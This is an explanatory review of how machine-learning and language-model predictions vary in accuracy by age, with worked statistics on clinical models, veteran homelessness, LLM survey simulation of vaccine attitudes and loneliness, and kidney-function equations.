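Metabolic syndrome means having at least three of five conditions: a large waist, high blood pressure, high blood sugar, high triglycerides and low HDL cholesterol. *Non-Invasive Prediction of Metabolic Syndrome Using Explainable Machine Learning* (Berdaweel, Al-Azzam and colleagues, 2026) tested models for identifying it without blood tests in 1,674 outpatients at four Jordanian hospitals, 65% of whom had it. The models used 12 inputs, including age, weight, body mass index (BMI), exercise and diet.

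| Age band | AUROC of the random forest | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 45 | 0.677 | 0.605 to 0.747 |
| 45 to 59 | 0.693 | 0.653 to 0.731 |
| 60 or over | 0.738 | 0.689 to 0.785 |
| Everyone | 0.745 | 0.723 to 0.767 |

Here the score rises with age, but the evidence is weak. The oldest band scores 0.061 higher than the youngest, with a p-value of about 0.16, so chance could explain the difference. The researchers say that they did not design the study to detect such differences and that its data cannot establish the mechanism.

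The score for everyone is higher than the score in any single band, probably because age was the second most influential predictor, after BMI.

The gap by BMI is clearer. AUROC was 0.747 for people with a BMI from 25 to 29.9 and 0.592 for those at 30 or more, a difference of almost five standard errors. If the age bands contained different shares of people with obesity, that alone could produce a difference by age. Splitting each age band at a BMI of 30 would test this, although some of the groups would be small.

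To check whether the high overall event rate limited the model, the researchers repeated the analysis on 1,000 people, half of them with the syndrome. The random forest's overall AUROC changed little, from 0.745 to 0.728, so the high overall event rate had not limited the model. This test does not show whether differences in event rate between the age bands affected their scores.

### Chest X-ray classifiers and a biological-age model

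The design of some studies makes age differences in performance hard to interpret, whichever group does worse. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven types of image classifier on each of four public datasets, three of which record age, to recognise findings such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. With the decision thresholds fixed in advance, the models did worse for the age groups with fewer images.

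A lack of training images is the obvious explanation, but others also fit the data. Software extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports, and two radiologists who reviewed a sample disagreed with many of the labels. If the software makes more mistakes on the longer reports of patients with several illnesses, scores for older patients will be lower. Some findings are also too rare to score by age. Only 48 images in the PadChest subset showed a collapsed lung, and the researchers kept a tenth of the data for testing, so only about five of those images would be in the test set.

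The study used only X-rays taken from back to front, so differences in the angle of the image do not explain the gap between age groups. But patients usually have to stand for that view, so the choice probably excluded many of the frailest older people, for whom the models might perform even worse.

Dunbayeva, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Predict Biological Age and its Longitudinal Drivers*, used measurements such as blood pressure, cholesterol and sleep to estimate age in 5,033 adults aged 40 to 70. They trained the model on visits in 2019 and 2020 and tested it on visits in 2021 and 2022. R² was 0.50 for women and 0.52 for men, with an RMSE of about 6 years for both.

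The test visits appear to come from the same people as the training visits. The most useful predictors were the yearly rates of change in each person's measurements, which were identical in both sets. A flexible model can use these rates to match a test visit to the same person's training visits and so predict their age to within two years. Without the rates of change, R² was only 0.13 for women and 0.11 for men. Differences between age groups could therefore reflect how well the model memorised individuals.

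R² would also be a poor way to compare those groups, because it drops when the age band is narrow. With an RMSE of 6 years, R² for people spread evenly from 55 to 70 would be about −0.9, even though the model's overall R² is 0.5.

### What a lower AUROC means for older patients

A lower AUROC means that the model is worse at ranking people in the band by risk. The table below uses the intensive care results to show how large the practical effects can be. It gives results per 1,000 patients if a hospital sets a separate threshold in each band to catch 80% of the deaths. It assumes that predicted risks, on a suitable scale, follow bell curves of equal width for patients who die and patients who survive.

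| | Ages 18 to 49 | Ages 80 or over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.955 | 0.853 |
| Deaths | 58 | 171 |
| Deaths caught | 46 | 137 |
| False alarms | 57 | 216 |
| Share of patients flagged | 10% | 35% |
| Share of alarms that are right | 45% | 39% |

The hospital would have to flag more than a third of the oldest patients, compared with 19% if the model ranked them as well as it ranks the youngest. The extra alarms result from the lower AUROC. Each alarm is almost as likely to be right as in the younger band, because deaths are more common among the oldest.

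A model can have a lower AUROC in one age band and still predict the average risk there correctly. In the intensive care study, the average predicted risk was about right in every band, so on average a doctor has no reason to adjust the estimates for older patients. Conversely, if every prediction in a band is too low by the same amount, the band's AUROC does not change. An evaluator who looked only at AUROC by age could therefore miss an error like the MMSE model's under-prediction for people in their eighties.

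The fall in AUROC with age also does not show that another tool would serve older patients better. Ismukhamedova and colleagues compared their models with SOFA and SAPS-II, two standard scores for how ill an intensive care patient is. Across all patients, AUROC was 0.731 for SOFA, 0.793 for SAPS-II and 0.897 for the model. The same comparison among patients aged 80 or over would be more useful to a doctor than the gap between old and young. If SAPS-II reached only 0.70 in that band, for example, the model's 0.853 would be a reason to use the model for those patients.

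The age gap is also no larger than the loss from moving the model to other hospitals. Without retraining, a version that used only the structured records had an AUROC of 0.833 in a Swiss hospital, 0.774 at Stanford and 0.727 across 208 US hospitals. Part of that loss arose because some of the model's inputs were missing elsewhere, and the researchers could reconstruct only 18% of them in the 208 hospitals. The AUROC of 0.85 for patients aged 80 or over comes from one hospital in Boston with all the inputs available, so it may not hold at other hospitals that adopt the model.

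## Results by age for social and survey prediction

Social and survey prediction raises two problems that mattered less for most of the clinical models. Some outcomes, such as homelessness, are so rare that precision-based scores depend mostly on the event rate. Others, such as opinions and loneliness, can only be checked against surveys, which may include few people of a given age.

### Homelessness among US veterans

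*Predicting first-episode homelessness among US Veterans using longitudinal EHR data* (Pandey, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the health records of 4,276,403 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, excluding anyone with a sign of homelessness in 2016 or the previous five years. Its models used 79 predictors recorded in 2016, including age, income, diagnoses, clinic visits and legal problems, to predict who would become homeless in the first 3, 6, 9 or 12 months of 2017.

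The researchers held out 5% of patients for testing and reported AUPRC by age. The table gives the nine-month results for ModernBERT, a language model that takes each patient's record as text and had the highest overall AUPRC for that period. The event rates and the last column were calculated from the published counts and scores.

| Age band | Veterans | Became homeless | Event rate | AUPRC (95% interval) | AUPRC / event rate |
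| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 to 29 | 7,105 | 174 | 2.4% | 8.9% (6.6 to 12.9) | 3.6 |
| 30 to 39 | 16,922 | 335 | 2.0% | 7.4% (5.9 to 9.6) | 3.7 |
| 40 to 49 | 18,618 | 268 | 1.4% | 6.8% (5.2 to 9.5) | 4.7 |
| 50 to 59 | 29,241 | 436 | 1.5% | 8.7% (7.1 to 11.1) | 5.9 |
| 60 to 69 | 63,979 | 513 | 0.8% | 4.6% (3.8 to 6.0) | 5.8 |
| 70 to 79 | 45,875 | 178 | 0.4% | 2.2% (1.5 to 4.2) | 5.7 |
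| 80 or over | 32,081 | 67 | 0.2% | 1.8% (0.6 to 6.1) | 8.5 |

The AUPRC is five times as high in the youngest band as in the oldest, but the event rate is almost twelve times as high. Random scores give an AUPRC about equal to the event rate, so the model's AUPRC is 3.6 times what chance would give for the youngest veterans and 8.5 times for the oldest.

This ratio is not a fair comparison either, because it tends to be higher when the event is rarer. A better check is to calculate the AUPRC each band would have if the model ranked people equally well in both. Suppose the AUROC were 0.78 in both bands, the model's value for all ages together, and predicted risks followed bell curves of equal width for people who became homeless and people who did not. The AUPRC would then be about 11% at ages 18 to 29 and 1.2% at 80 or over. Both figures lie inside the published intervals, so these results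 do not show that the model ranks older veterans less well.

The oldest band's score is also very uncertain. AUPRC is usually the average of the precision at each person who had the event, here 67 people. If the highest-ranked veteran became homeless, that one person would add 1/67, or 1.5 percentage points, to the score. The other two models scored 2.2% and 4.3% for this band. The study labels an estimate unreliable if there are fewer than 20 events or the interval is more than 12 percentage points wide. The width limit has little effect when scores are below 10%, so the oldest band's interval passes even though its upper end is eleven times its lower end.

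Pandey and colleagues conclude that the models did best in mid-life and worse "at the extremes of age". The raw scores for the youngest don't fit this, since two of the three models had their highest AUPRC at ages 18 to 29. They also found significant differences between age groups with a likelihood ratio test, which checks whether the relationship between predictions and outcomes varies by age. A model can rank people equally well within each band and still fail this test if the same score means a different risk at 30 than at 80.

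The training method could have caused such a difference. To balance the training set, the researchers kept only some of the veterans who did not become homeless, matching them on age group, gender and race. If this made homelessness equally common at every age in the training data, the models could not learn that it is much rarer among older veterans. In an analysis of the predictors, being aged 70 to 79 and being 80 or over consistently ranked among those that raised the estimated risk most, although homelessness was least common in those age bands.

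A programme that contacts the highest-scoring veterans of all ages could contact too many older people and miss younger ones. Among the 1% of veterans with the highest ModernBERT scores, 11% became homeless within nine months, accounting for 12% of all cases. The study gives these figures for all ages together. The share of cases caught in each age band would show whether the single ranking works for both younger and older veterans.

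The event rate also complicates comparisons between time periods. It rose from 0.32% for the three-month prediction to 1.19% for the twelve-month prediction. The AUPRC of another model, XGBoost, rose from 2.2% to 6.7%, while its AUROC fell slightly, from 0.80 to 0.78. The researchers conclude that homelessness is harder to predict in the near term, but the higher event rate may explain some of the rise in AUPRC.

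### Vaccine attitudes in the General Social Survey

Some researchers now use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person, and the model predicts that person's answer. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) tested three fairly small or older models on 340 people from the 2022 General Social Survey, a large US survey. Each prompt gave a person's age, sex, education, family income, religion and party. The models predicted how strongly the person agreed that vaccines are safe, on a five-point scale, and how much confidence they had in federal oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety, on a three-point scale.

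When predicting confidence in oversight, all three models had their largest errors for people aged 56 or over. Older people also differ from younger ones in party, education and religion, so the researchers regressed the absolute error for each person on all six traits at once. The table shows the age effect after adjusting for the other traits, with standard errors in brackets. All errors are in points on the answer scale.

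| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight: MAE at 56 or over | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Oversight: change in error per 10 years of age | +0.047 (0.016) | +0.039 (0.018) | +0.017 (0.017) |
| Oversight: change per step towards Republican | +0.008 (0.015) | +0.027 (0.017) | +0.063 (0.016) |
| Safety: change in error per 10 years of age | −0.043 (0.023) | +0.031 (0.023) | −0.022 (0.022) |
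| Safety: change per step towards Republican | +0.051 (0.023) | +0.192 (0.024) | +0.122 (0.025) |

With the other traits held constant, GPT-5.4-mini's expected error on the oversight question is 0.19 points higher for a person of 70 than for one of 30, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's is 0.16 points higher. The difference for Gemini 3 Flash is 0.07 points, which could be due to chance, and party explains more of that model's errors than age does. If the six age effects in the table are treated as one family of tests, only GPT-5.4-mini's effect on the oversight question passes the Holm–Bonferroni correction. All six traits together account for 4% to 7% of the variation in errors on that question.

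Prediction error on vaccine safety shows no clear age effect and varies much more by party. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an MAE of 1.62 for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats.

The models predicted strong confidence too rarely, which may explain the age effect on oversight. Of the 340 people, 43% had a great deal of confidence, but GPT-5.4-mini predicted that answer for only 5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 14% and Gemini 3 Flash for 28%. If older people were more likely to have a great deal of confidence, the models would make larger errors for them, especially GPT-5.4-mini. The age effects in the table follow the same order, from GPT-5.4-mini with the largest to Gemini 3 Flash with the smallest, though three models are too few to prove much. Comparing the mean signed error across age bands would test this explanation.

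GPT-5.4-mini gave the middle answer for 86% of people. If a model gave that answer for everyone, its MAE in any band would equal the share of people there who chose one of the other two answers. That share was 62% for the whole sample. An MAE of 0.71 for older people could therefore mean mainly that fewer of them chose the middle answer.

Huang and Lee also compared the models with an ordered logit, a regression for answers that have a natural order. The regression used the same six traits and was trained on other people in the sample before predicting each person's answer. Its MAE was lower in five of the six combinations of model and question. In the sixth, Gemini 3 Flash on oversight, the two MAEs were statistically indistinguishable (0.52 for the model and 0.49 for the regression). The comparison favours the regression, which learned from about 300 real answers while the language models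 had none. The results still show that the six traits contain information that the models did not use well.

To check whether older people's answers are harder to predict, an evaluator can calculate the regression's MAE by age. If it rises as steeply as a language model's, the language model is probably not the cause of the increase.

These results may not apply to other surveys. Only 38% of eligible respondents took part in the web-only follow-up that asked the vaccine questions, so the older people in the sample may be unusual for their age. The results also depend on the prompt. Putting party first in a formal, survey-style prompt raised agreement on oversight in all three models, though Gemini 3 Flash's gain was not significant after correction. Earlier studies that Huang and Lee cite differ on which ages are hardest to simulate. Older people were easier to simulate in the US part of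 one study, but accuracy fell with age in another, most clearly in Chile.

### The age gap in loneliness

A model can also be wrong about the difference between age groups. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) compared three language models with a 2022 survey of France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. The survey measured loneliness on a three-question scale from 3 (least lonely) to 9 (most lonely). In all four countries, respondents aged 18 to 34 were lonelier on average than those aged 65 or over.

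For each country and age group, the researchers had each model answer the questions as a person of that age, 50 times with each of three prompt wordings. The table gives the average scores, with the younger group first.

| Country | Survey | Mistral Small 4 | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | 5.05 / 4.06 | 5.09 / 6.02 | 5.43 / 5.19 | 4.34 / 3.40 |
| Italy | 5.09 / 4.19 | 4.80 / 6.03 | 5.33 / 5.98 | 4.27 / 3.41 |
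| Poland | 5.38 / 4.27 | 4.90 / 6.27 | 5.61 / 6.00 | 4.37 / 3.74 |
| Sweden | 5.25 / 3.95 | 4.76 / 4.80 | 5.04 / 4.57 | 4.11 / 3.37 |

With all three wordings, Mistral predicted more loneliness among older adults than young adults in France, Italy and Poland, and Terra did so in Italy and Poland, the reverse of the survey results. Their scores for young adults were within about half a point of the survey's, but their scores for older adults were 0.6 to 2.0 points too high. This fits the common stereotype that older people are lonely, although the study's design cannot establish the cause.

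DeepSeek got the direction of the gap right everywhere, but it underestimated loneliness in both age groups. The error in a gap is the older group's error minus the younger group's, so two equal errors cancel. In France, DeepSeek's mean was 0.71 points too low for younger adults and 0.66 too low for older ones, so its gap was off by only 0.06 points (calculated from unrounded figures). In Italy the gap was off by 0.03. Reporting only the gap would make DeepSeek look almost perfect in both countries.

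Some of the French result also comes from averaging over the three wordings. DeepSeek's gap was 0.55 points too high with the first wording, and 0.20 and 0.17 points too low with the other two. Terra's French gap was even less stable. Its sign changed with the wording, and the gap went from +0.50 to −1.67 in a small test that reversed the order of the answer options.

Stating the person's age in the prompt often made the predictions worse. Without the age, a model gives one average for both age groups, so its mean absolute error over the two groups is at least half the true gap between them. With the age, the error can be smaller than that, but it was in only one of the twelve combinations of model and country, Terra in Sweden. Mistral's error was higher with the age than without it in all four countries.

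The researchers then had the models estimate the distribution of scores in each age group instead of answering as one person. This reduced the gap error for Mistral and Terra in every country. DeepSeek's group averages became more accurate, but its gap became less accurate because the errors in those averages no longer cancelled out. Some of DeepSeek's simulated averages are less reliable because, for older adults with one wording, only 41 to 44 of the 50 answers in each country were usable.

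### Sampling error in the survey itself

The survey averages in the loneliness study are also estimates. Only 98 people aged 65 or over in Poland gave usable answers, and survey weights reduced their effective number to 70. In a second sample from the same survey, recruited from online panels, the French age gap was −0.52 points instead of −1.00. Measured against that sample, the error in DeepSeek's directly estimated French gap was 0.15 instead of 0.62, although its predictions had not changed.

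When the reference is a group average or percentage, its sampling error inflates the model's MSE just as random label errors do. Averaged over many questions, and provided that the survey's error is unrelated to the model's,

apparent MSE = true MSE + sampling variance of the survey figure

The sampling variance of a percentage is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true share and n is the number of respondents in the band. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that splits people 60 to 40. With 100 respondents, the survey's own RMSE is about 4.9 percentage points for each answer. The table shows how this sampling error affects the results for a model whose true RMSE is 4 points in every age band.

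| People surveyed in the band | Survey's own RMSE | Model's apparent RMSE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 6.9 points | 8.0 points |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 6.3 points |
| 400 | 2.4 points | 4.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 4.3 points |

The model is equally accurate in all four bands, but its error looks almost twice as large in the smallest band as in the largest. To correct for this, Bang and colleagues subtract the expected sampling variance from the MSE before comparing models on small groups. The correction works for an average over many questions, but for a single question the corrected MSE can be negative. For weighted surveys, n should be the effective sample size.

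The vaccine study doesn't have this problem, because it compares each prediction with one person's answer. A small age band makes the MAE less certain but doesn't raise it on average.

Sampling error also limits how closely any model can match the loneliness survey. Based on the published intervals, the standard error of the survey's age gap is about 0.19 points in France and 0.21 in Italy. A model that predicted the true gap exactly would still miss the survey's figure by about 0.15 points in France and 0.17 in Italy on average. DeepSeek's errors of 0.06 and 0.03 are smaller than that, so they must be partly due to luck.

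Bang and colleagues also express a model's accuracy as the number of random respondents a poll would need to match the MSE of the model's predictions. They tested models on US polls that gave results for twenty groups, defined by demographics, past vote, ideology and party. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, was as accurate as a poll of 27 people per group, or 163 per group when the prompt included the poll's overall result for the same question.

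Survey noise makes up a larger share of a model's apparent error when the model is more accurate. In an age band with 100 respondents, sampling variance accounts for about 21% of the apparent MSE of a model as accurate as a sample of 27 people, but 62% for a model as accurate as a sample of 163. Without the correction, an evaluation of the more accurate model would mainly measure the survey's error.

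The study also helps to explain why errors cancelled in the loneliness results. A model's errors for a group and for the whole population were correlated (0.68 to 0.89), so a predicted difference between groups can be more accurate than either prediction alone. Errors do not always cancel, however, since most of the error from Mistral and Terra was for older adults only.

Subtracting sampling variance does not correct other survey errors, such as nonresponse among older people, or show whether a model was trained on the published results. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on General Social Survey questions but only 13 to 79 on six other survey programmes, which Bang and colleagues consider a possible sign of memorisation. They therefore also tested the models on polls taken after training, where Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 49 respondents. The loneliness survey dates from 2022, so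 a model could match it closely partly because its training data included published findings.

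## Reducing the difference or limiting the model's use

A remedy can only work if it acts on the cause of the gap. The table pairs each likely cause with a remedy.

| Likely cause of the higher error | Remedy to try | How it commonly fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A shift shared by the whole band | Recalibrate the band | The next clinic has a different shift |
| A model form that does not fit the band | Age interactions, a more flexible model or a separate model | Too few people to fit the extra coefficients |
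| Too few training people in the band | More data from the band | The new recruits differ from the patients |
| Missing information | New predictors | Clinics rarely collect them |
| Training dominated by the largest band | Heavier weights for the weak band | Other bands get worse |
| An outcome that is harder to predict at that age | Wider intervals, human checks, narrower use | Staff time runs out |

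### Recalibrating one band

The MMSE model, which estimates a 30-point cognitive score from a short tablet task, has a gap that recalibration can partly close. In the external data, its predictions for the 56 people aged 80 to 89 were 2.25 points too low on average, and the RMSE was 3.34. Adding 2.25 to each of those predictions removes the mean error and leaves only the spread:

√(3.34² − 2.25²) = √(11.16 − 5.06) ≈ 2.5

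No constant can do better than that. The RMSE for all 238 people would fall from 2.62 to about 2.4.

Even this figure is slightly flattering, because the same 56 people supply the correction and the test. Their mean error after correction is zero by construction, whereas new people will not have exactly the same shift. If the errors have variance σ² and m people supply the correction, the expected mean squared error is

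- σ² × (1 − 1/m) when the evaluator tests the correction on the same people
- σ² × (1 + 1/m) when the evaluator tests it on new people

With 56 people the two RMSEs are 2.47 and 2.51. With nine people and the same spread they would be 2.35 and 2.63, and the difference grows when the correction has more than one parameter. By the same formula, a correction helps on average only if the true shift is larger than σ/√m. For the 46 people under 60, the mean error was +0.24 and σ/√m is about 0.31, so correcting their predictions would probably make them worse on average.

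A correction estimated in one study can also do harm in another. In the original study's held-out test set, the mean error for people in their eighties was only −0.43. Adding 2.25 there would make the predictions 1.82 points too high on average and raise the RMSE from 3.07 to about 3.5. Jannati and colleagues point out that overestimates near the lower cut-off for the Alzheimer's drugs could send forward patients who are outside the treatment range. Each clinic therefore needs to estimate the shift on its own patients and check it on later ones. *Geriatric End-of-Life Screening Tool*, a study of a model that predicts death within six months, updated the model on data from 2017 and 2018 and tested the result on data from 2019 to 2021.

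Correcting by band also creates jumps. If the correction is 1.26 points for people in their seventies and 2.25 for people in their eighties, a person's predicted score rises by about a point on their 80th birthday. Correcting with a smooth curve fitted to the errors by age avoids this.

For a predicted probability, the simplest correction changes only the model's intercept, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If the factor is 2, a risk of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) becomes 18% (odds of 2 to 9). *Development and validation of the predictive risk of death model* describes this method for Japanese intensive care units, where an older model ranked patients well but predicted too many deaths. *Practical Application of the Dementia Risk Algorithm* uses it to adjust a model developed in people aged 70 or over. Its calculator resets the intercept for anyone younger, because dementia is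 much rarer among them. The method relies on the other predictors having the same effect in both age groups.

Two more flexible methods are Platt scaling, which also adjusts how steeply the predicted risk rises, and isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. Neither can repair the ranking within a band, so they won't fix a low AUROC.

Correcting a test score for age can lose information. An age-corrected MMSE score compares a person with others of the same age. If cognitive impairment is more common among older people, their lower scores partly reflect real impairment, and the correction removes some of that signal. *On the choice of using raw or demographically-corrected scores* (2026) compared raw and corrected scores using data from OASIS-3, a study of ageing and dementia. At most thresholds, it estimated that raw scores identified impairment better than scores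 corrected by age quartile.

### Age interactions and flexible models

An interaction lets the effect of one predictor depend on the value of another. In a memory model, a term for age multiplied by blood pressure would let high blood pressure count for less at 85 than at 55. A spline lets the prediction follow a curve with age, for example by staying flat until 70 and falling afterwards. Tree-based models find both kinds of pattern without the developer specifying them.

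Each extra term takes more data to estimate, and a flexible model may fit the few oldest people in the training set too closely. Its predictions can also be erratic just beyond the ages in the data. The developer should therefore choose the terms on one part of the data and compare band errors on another.

### Kidney function in young adults

The dispute over kidney equations shows how much the form of the age term can matter. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys filter each minute, which doctors adjust to a standard body surface area of 1.73 square metres. Measuring it involves injecting a marker and taking blood samples over several hours, so laboratories usually estimate it from age, sex and creatinine, a waste product of muscle.

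US laboratories use the 2021 equation of the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI). According to NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*, a page by the US kidney disease institute, the version for men is

GFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^a × 0.9938^age

where creatinine is in mg/dL and the exponent a is −0.302 up to 0.9 and −1.200 above it. With creatinine held constant, every year of adult life lowers the estimate by 0.6%.

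Delanaye, Derain-Dubourg and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating glomerular filtration in young people*, explain why this shape does not fit the young. Measured GFR is level from age 2 to about 40 and then declines, but creatinine rises during adolescence as muscles grow. The European Kidney Function Consortium (EKFC) equation therefore includes no decline with age before 40. It also divides each person's creatinine by a reference value, Q, the median for healthy people of the same sex and, up to age 25, the same age.

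For European men, the median creatinine, Q, is 0.82 mg/dL at 18 and 0.90 from 25 onwards. If an 18-year-old and a 40-year-old each have the median creatinine for their age, the CKD-EPI equation gives 131 for the younger man and 111 for the older. The EKFC equation gives both the same estimate, because each man's creatinine divided by Q is 1.

Delanaye and colleagues compared the equations with measured GFR in 2,366 people aged 18 to 25. The table also includes a competing US study. Errors are estimated minus measured GFR, in mL/min per 1.73 m².

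| People aged 18 to 25 | Median error, CKD-EPI 2021 | Median error, EKFC | Within 30% of measured, CKD-EPI 2021 | Within 30% of measured, EKFC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Europe, 1,892 people | +17.4 | +2.3 | 65% | 84% |
| Europe, the 240 not used to develop EKFC | +19.5 | +5.3 | 64% | 87% |
| US, 474 people | +7.0 | +0.4 | 74% | 79% |
| Competing US study, 276 people | +3.3 | −11.0 | 90% | 90% |

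The EKFC equation mostly corrects a shift in the errors. In the European data, the middle half of the errors spanned 23.5 units for CKD-EPI and 21.4 for EKFC, so estimates for individuals remain imprecise. Replacing the age-dependent Q values with fixed adult ones made little difference, which suggests that, within this band, the flat age term matters more than the rescaling. The 240 people in the second row are the fairest test in Europe. EKFC's median error for them was twice as large as for the whole European group, but still far smaller than CKD-EPI's.

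The evidence for CKD-EPI comes from a study by Lesley Inker of Tufts Medical Center, who led the development of the 2021 equation. MDedge's *CKD-EPI eGFR formula surpasses alternatives in young adults* (2023) reports that she and her colleagues tested it on 1,491 people aged 18 to 40. The median error was 0.5 units for CKD-EPI and 4.9 for EKFC, which underestimated kidney function. The difference was larger at ages 18 to 25 (last row of the table). For every equation in the study, 88% to 90% of estimates were within 30% of the measured value.

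Delanaye and Pottel (2024), in *EKFC Versus CKD-EPI Equation in Young Adults?*, raise three objections to this study. It did not use the correct US values of Q (0.97 mg/dL for men), which are higher than the European ones, and a Q that is too low makes the estimate too low. Most of the young people came from two cohorts that included patients with type 1 diabetes, whose kidneys were filtering unusually fast, at averages of 131 and 149. Their creatinine was also surprisingly high for such fast filtration, which may point to a calibration problem in the laboratory. Delanaye and Pottel are the main developers of the EKFC equation, so each equation's developers find that their own does better.

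The unusual patients probably explain part of the conflict. *Which glomerular filtration rate estimation equations should be used in youth*, a study of young people with type 1 diabetes, found that EKFC underestimated their GFR by about 27 units. Delanaye and colleagues found that CKD-EPI did better among people with a measured GFR of 120 or more. This is partly regression toward the mean. Selecting people for high measured values makes most estimates look too low, so an equation that usually overestimates will look better. When Delanaye and colleagues grouped people by estimated GFR instead, CKD-EPI no longer did better.

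Evidence from Europe has continued to favour EKFC. De Mul, Bres and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing Kidney Disease*, found that in Lyon the 2009 CKD-EPI equation overestimated GFR by about 20 units at ages 18 to 25. EMJ's *UKKW 2026* (2026) reports a study of 15,879 adults at 11 UK centres in which 83.6% of EKFC estimates and 70.1% of CKD-EPI 2021 estimates were within 30% of the measured value. Accuracy was lower for people under 25.

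Switching equations to reduce error in one age band also affects others. In Lyon, switching from CKD-EPI 2009 to EKFC lowered the median estimate by 16 units at ages 18 to 25, where the error was largest, but moved only 8 of 2,359 people below 60 units, the threshold for chronic kidney disease. Among those aged 70 or over, it lowered the estimate by about 8 units and moved 711 of 7,543 people below the threshold, even though the equations were about equally accurate at that age.

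Russel, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Changing from the CKD-EPI to the EKFC creatinine equation*, studied the same switch among 1.78 million adults in Stockholm. Their co-authors include developers of both equations. With the switch, the share of people with a GFR below 60 rose from 4.5% to 6.2%, and referrals to kidney specialists would rise by 22%. After adjustment for age, people whom the switch moved to a worse category had about the same risk of death as people whose category did not change, and a lower risk of kidney failure. Delanaye, Cavalier and Pottel, in *Where is the eye of the storm of eGFR formulas?*, interpret the extra cases as better detection, but the Stockholm results give only limited support for this.

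International guidelines from 2024 recommend using one validated equation across as wide an area as possible, but practice now differs by region. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and US pharmacy organizations backed CKD-EPI 2021 for drug dosing. European kidney and laboratory associations have argued against using that equation in Europe, according to *Prevalence of Hyperkalemia in a Contemporary European Cohort*. The case for EKFC is strong for Europeans aged 18 to 25 but unsettled for young Americans, because the two US datasets disagree and contain different kinds of people.

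### New predictors

If a gap between age bands comes from missing information, a new predictor can narrow it without any adjustment for age. Cystatin C, like creatinine, is a blood marker of kidney function, but it depends less on muscle. Inker, Tighiouart and colleagues (2023), in *CKD-EPI and EKFC GFR Estimating Equations*, tested equations on 4,050 adults from 12 studies. Equations that used both markers were more accurate than those that used one, and performed more consistently across age, sex and racial groups. More than 90% of their estimates were within 30% of the measured value. Inker and colleagues conclude that no current equation based on creatinine alone can maximize both accuracy and uniformity across regions.

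Adding a predictor requires another test, which laboratories do not yet run routinely. NIDDK says that using both markers matters most when the estimate is close to a decision value, so a clinic could order the second test only for those patients. The new predictor can also be unreliable, since illness and medication may change it. The gap in error between age bands can widen if people in the band with the largest error are the most likely to lack the measurement.

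### Separate models for each band

Training a separate model for each age band allows a predictor to matter at one age and not at another, but each model learns from fewer people. For a linear model, training variance is roughly the noise variance times the number of coefficients, divided by the number of training people. Suppose the noise variance is 36 and the model has 16 coefficients. Training on 1,000 people of all ages gives a training variance of about 0.6, while training on the 100 oldest gives about 5.8. The separate model is better for the oldest band only if the shared model's systematic errors there are typically larger than about 2.3 points.

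Jin, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Age-Specific Prognostic Models for Sepsis-Associated Acute Kidney Injury*, built separate models by age for 3,662 intensive care patients whose kidneys had failed suddenly during a severe infection. The models predicted death using predictors such as the type of infection, blood lactate and drugs that raise blood pressure. The last column gives the AUROC of the standard SOFA score for comparison.

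| Age band | Patients | Deaths | AUROC, separate model (95% interval) | AUROC, SOFA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 65 | 1,207 | 387 | 0.753 (0.721 to 0.785) | 0.691 |
| 65 to 80 | 1,571 | 511 | 0.769 (0.743 to 0.796) | 0.678 |
| Over 80 | 884 | 254 | 0.770 (0.737 to 0.803) | 0.657 |

SOFA ranked patients less accurately as they got older, but the separate models' ranking did not get less accurate with age. The researchers did not compare the separate models with a single model that used the same predictors for everyone, so the gain over SOFA could come from the better predictors alone rather than from splitting by age. Their published methods also describe no separate test set, so the AUROCs are probably too high, especially in the oldest band, which had fewer deaths than the researchers' target of 300. The model for that band uses the length of the intensive care stay, which nobody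 knows on the first day.

*Are prognostic tools losing accuracy?* compares a standard score with an age-calibrated score developed on 3,042 patients in a Brazilian intensive care unit. The new score had an AUROC of 0.80 for the very elderly, against 0.72 for the standard score, and the two were similar at other ages. The comparison has a similar weakness, because the new score had the advantage of being developed on the same unit's patients.

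Separate models also give different estimates at the boundary between age bands. US children's kidney specialists use an equation for patients up to 25, but laboratories switch to CKD-EPI at 18, so a 20-year-old can have two different estimates on the same day. Josef Coresh, who worked on the 2021 equation, told MDedge that the change is "not huge", perhaps 5 units. A single model with age interactions avoids the jump, and penalizing the interactions keeps the fitted relationships similar across bands unless the data clearly show a difference.

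### Updating a model for older patients

A model built for one age group can still fail for that group elsewhere. ELDER-ICU predicts death in hospital for intensive care patients aged 65 or over. *Illness severity assessment of older adults in critical illness* lists its main predictors, which include code status (whether staff should attempt resuscitation) and a nutrition index for older people.

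Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter validation and updating of the ELDER-ICU model for severity assessment*, tested it at 12 centres. The AUROC was between 0.804 and 0.864 in the US and Austria, but 0.753 in South Korea and 0.698 in China. They then tried three ways to update it:

- **Recalibration**, with Platt scaling or isotonic regression, improved the agreement between predicted and observed risks across the centres.
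- **Incremental training**, which continues training the existing model on local patients, improved results at most centres.
- **Retraining** on local data raised the AUROC by 0.066 in South Korea and 0.076 in China, to about 0.82 and 0.77.

The largest gains came where the original model had done worst. Duan and colleagues compared only versions of a model for older people, so their results do not show whether a model for all adults would have done as well.

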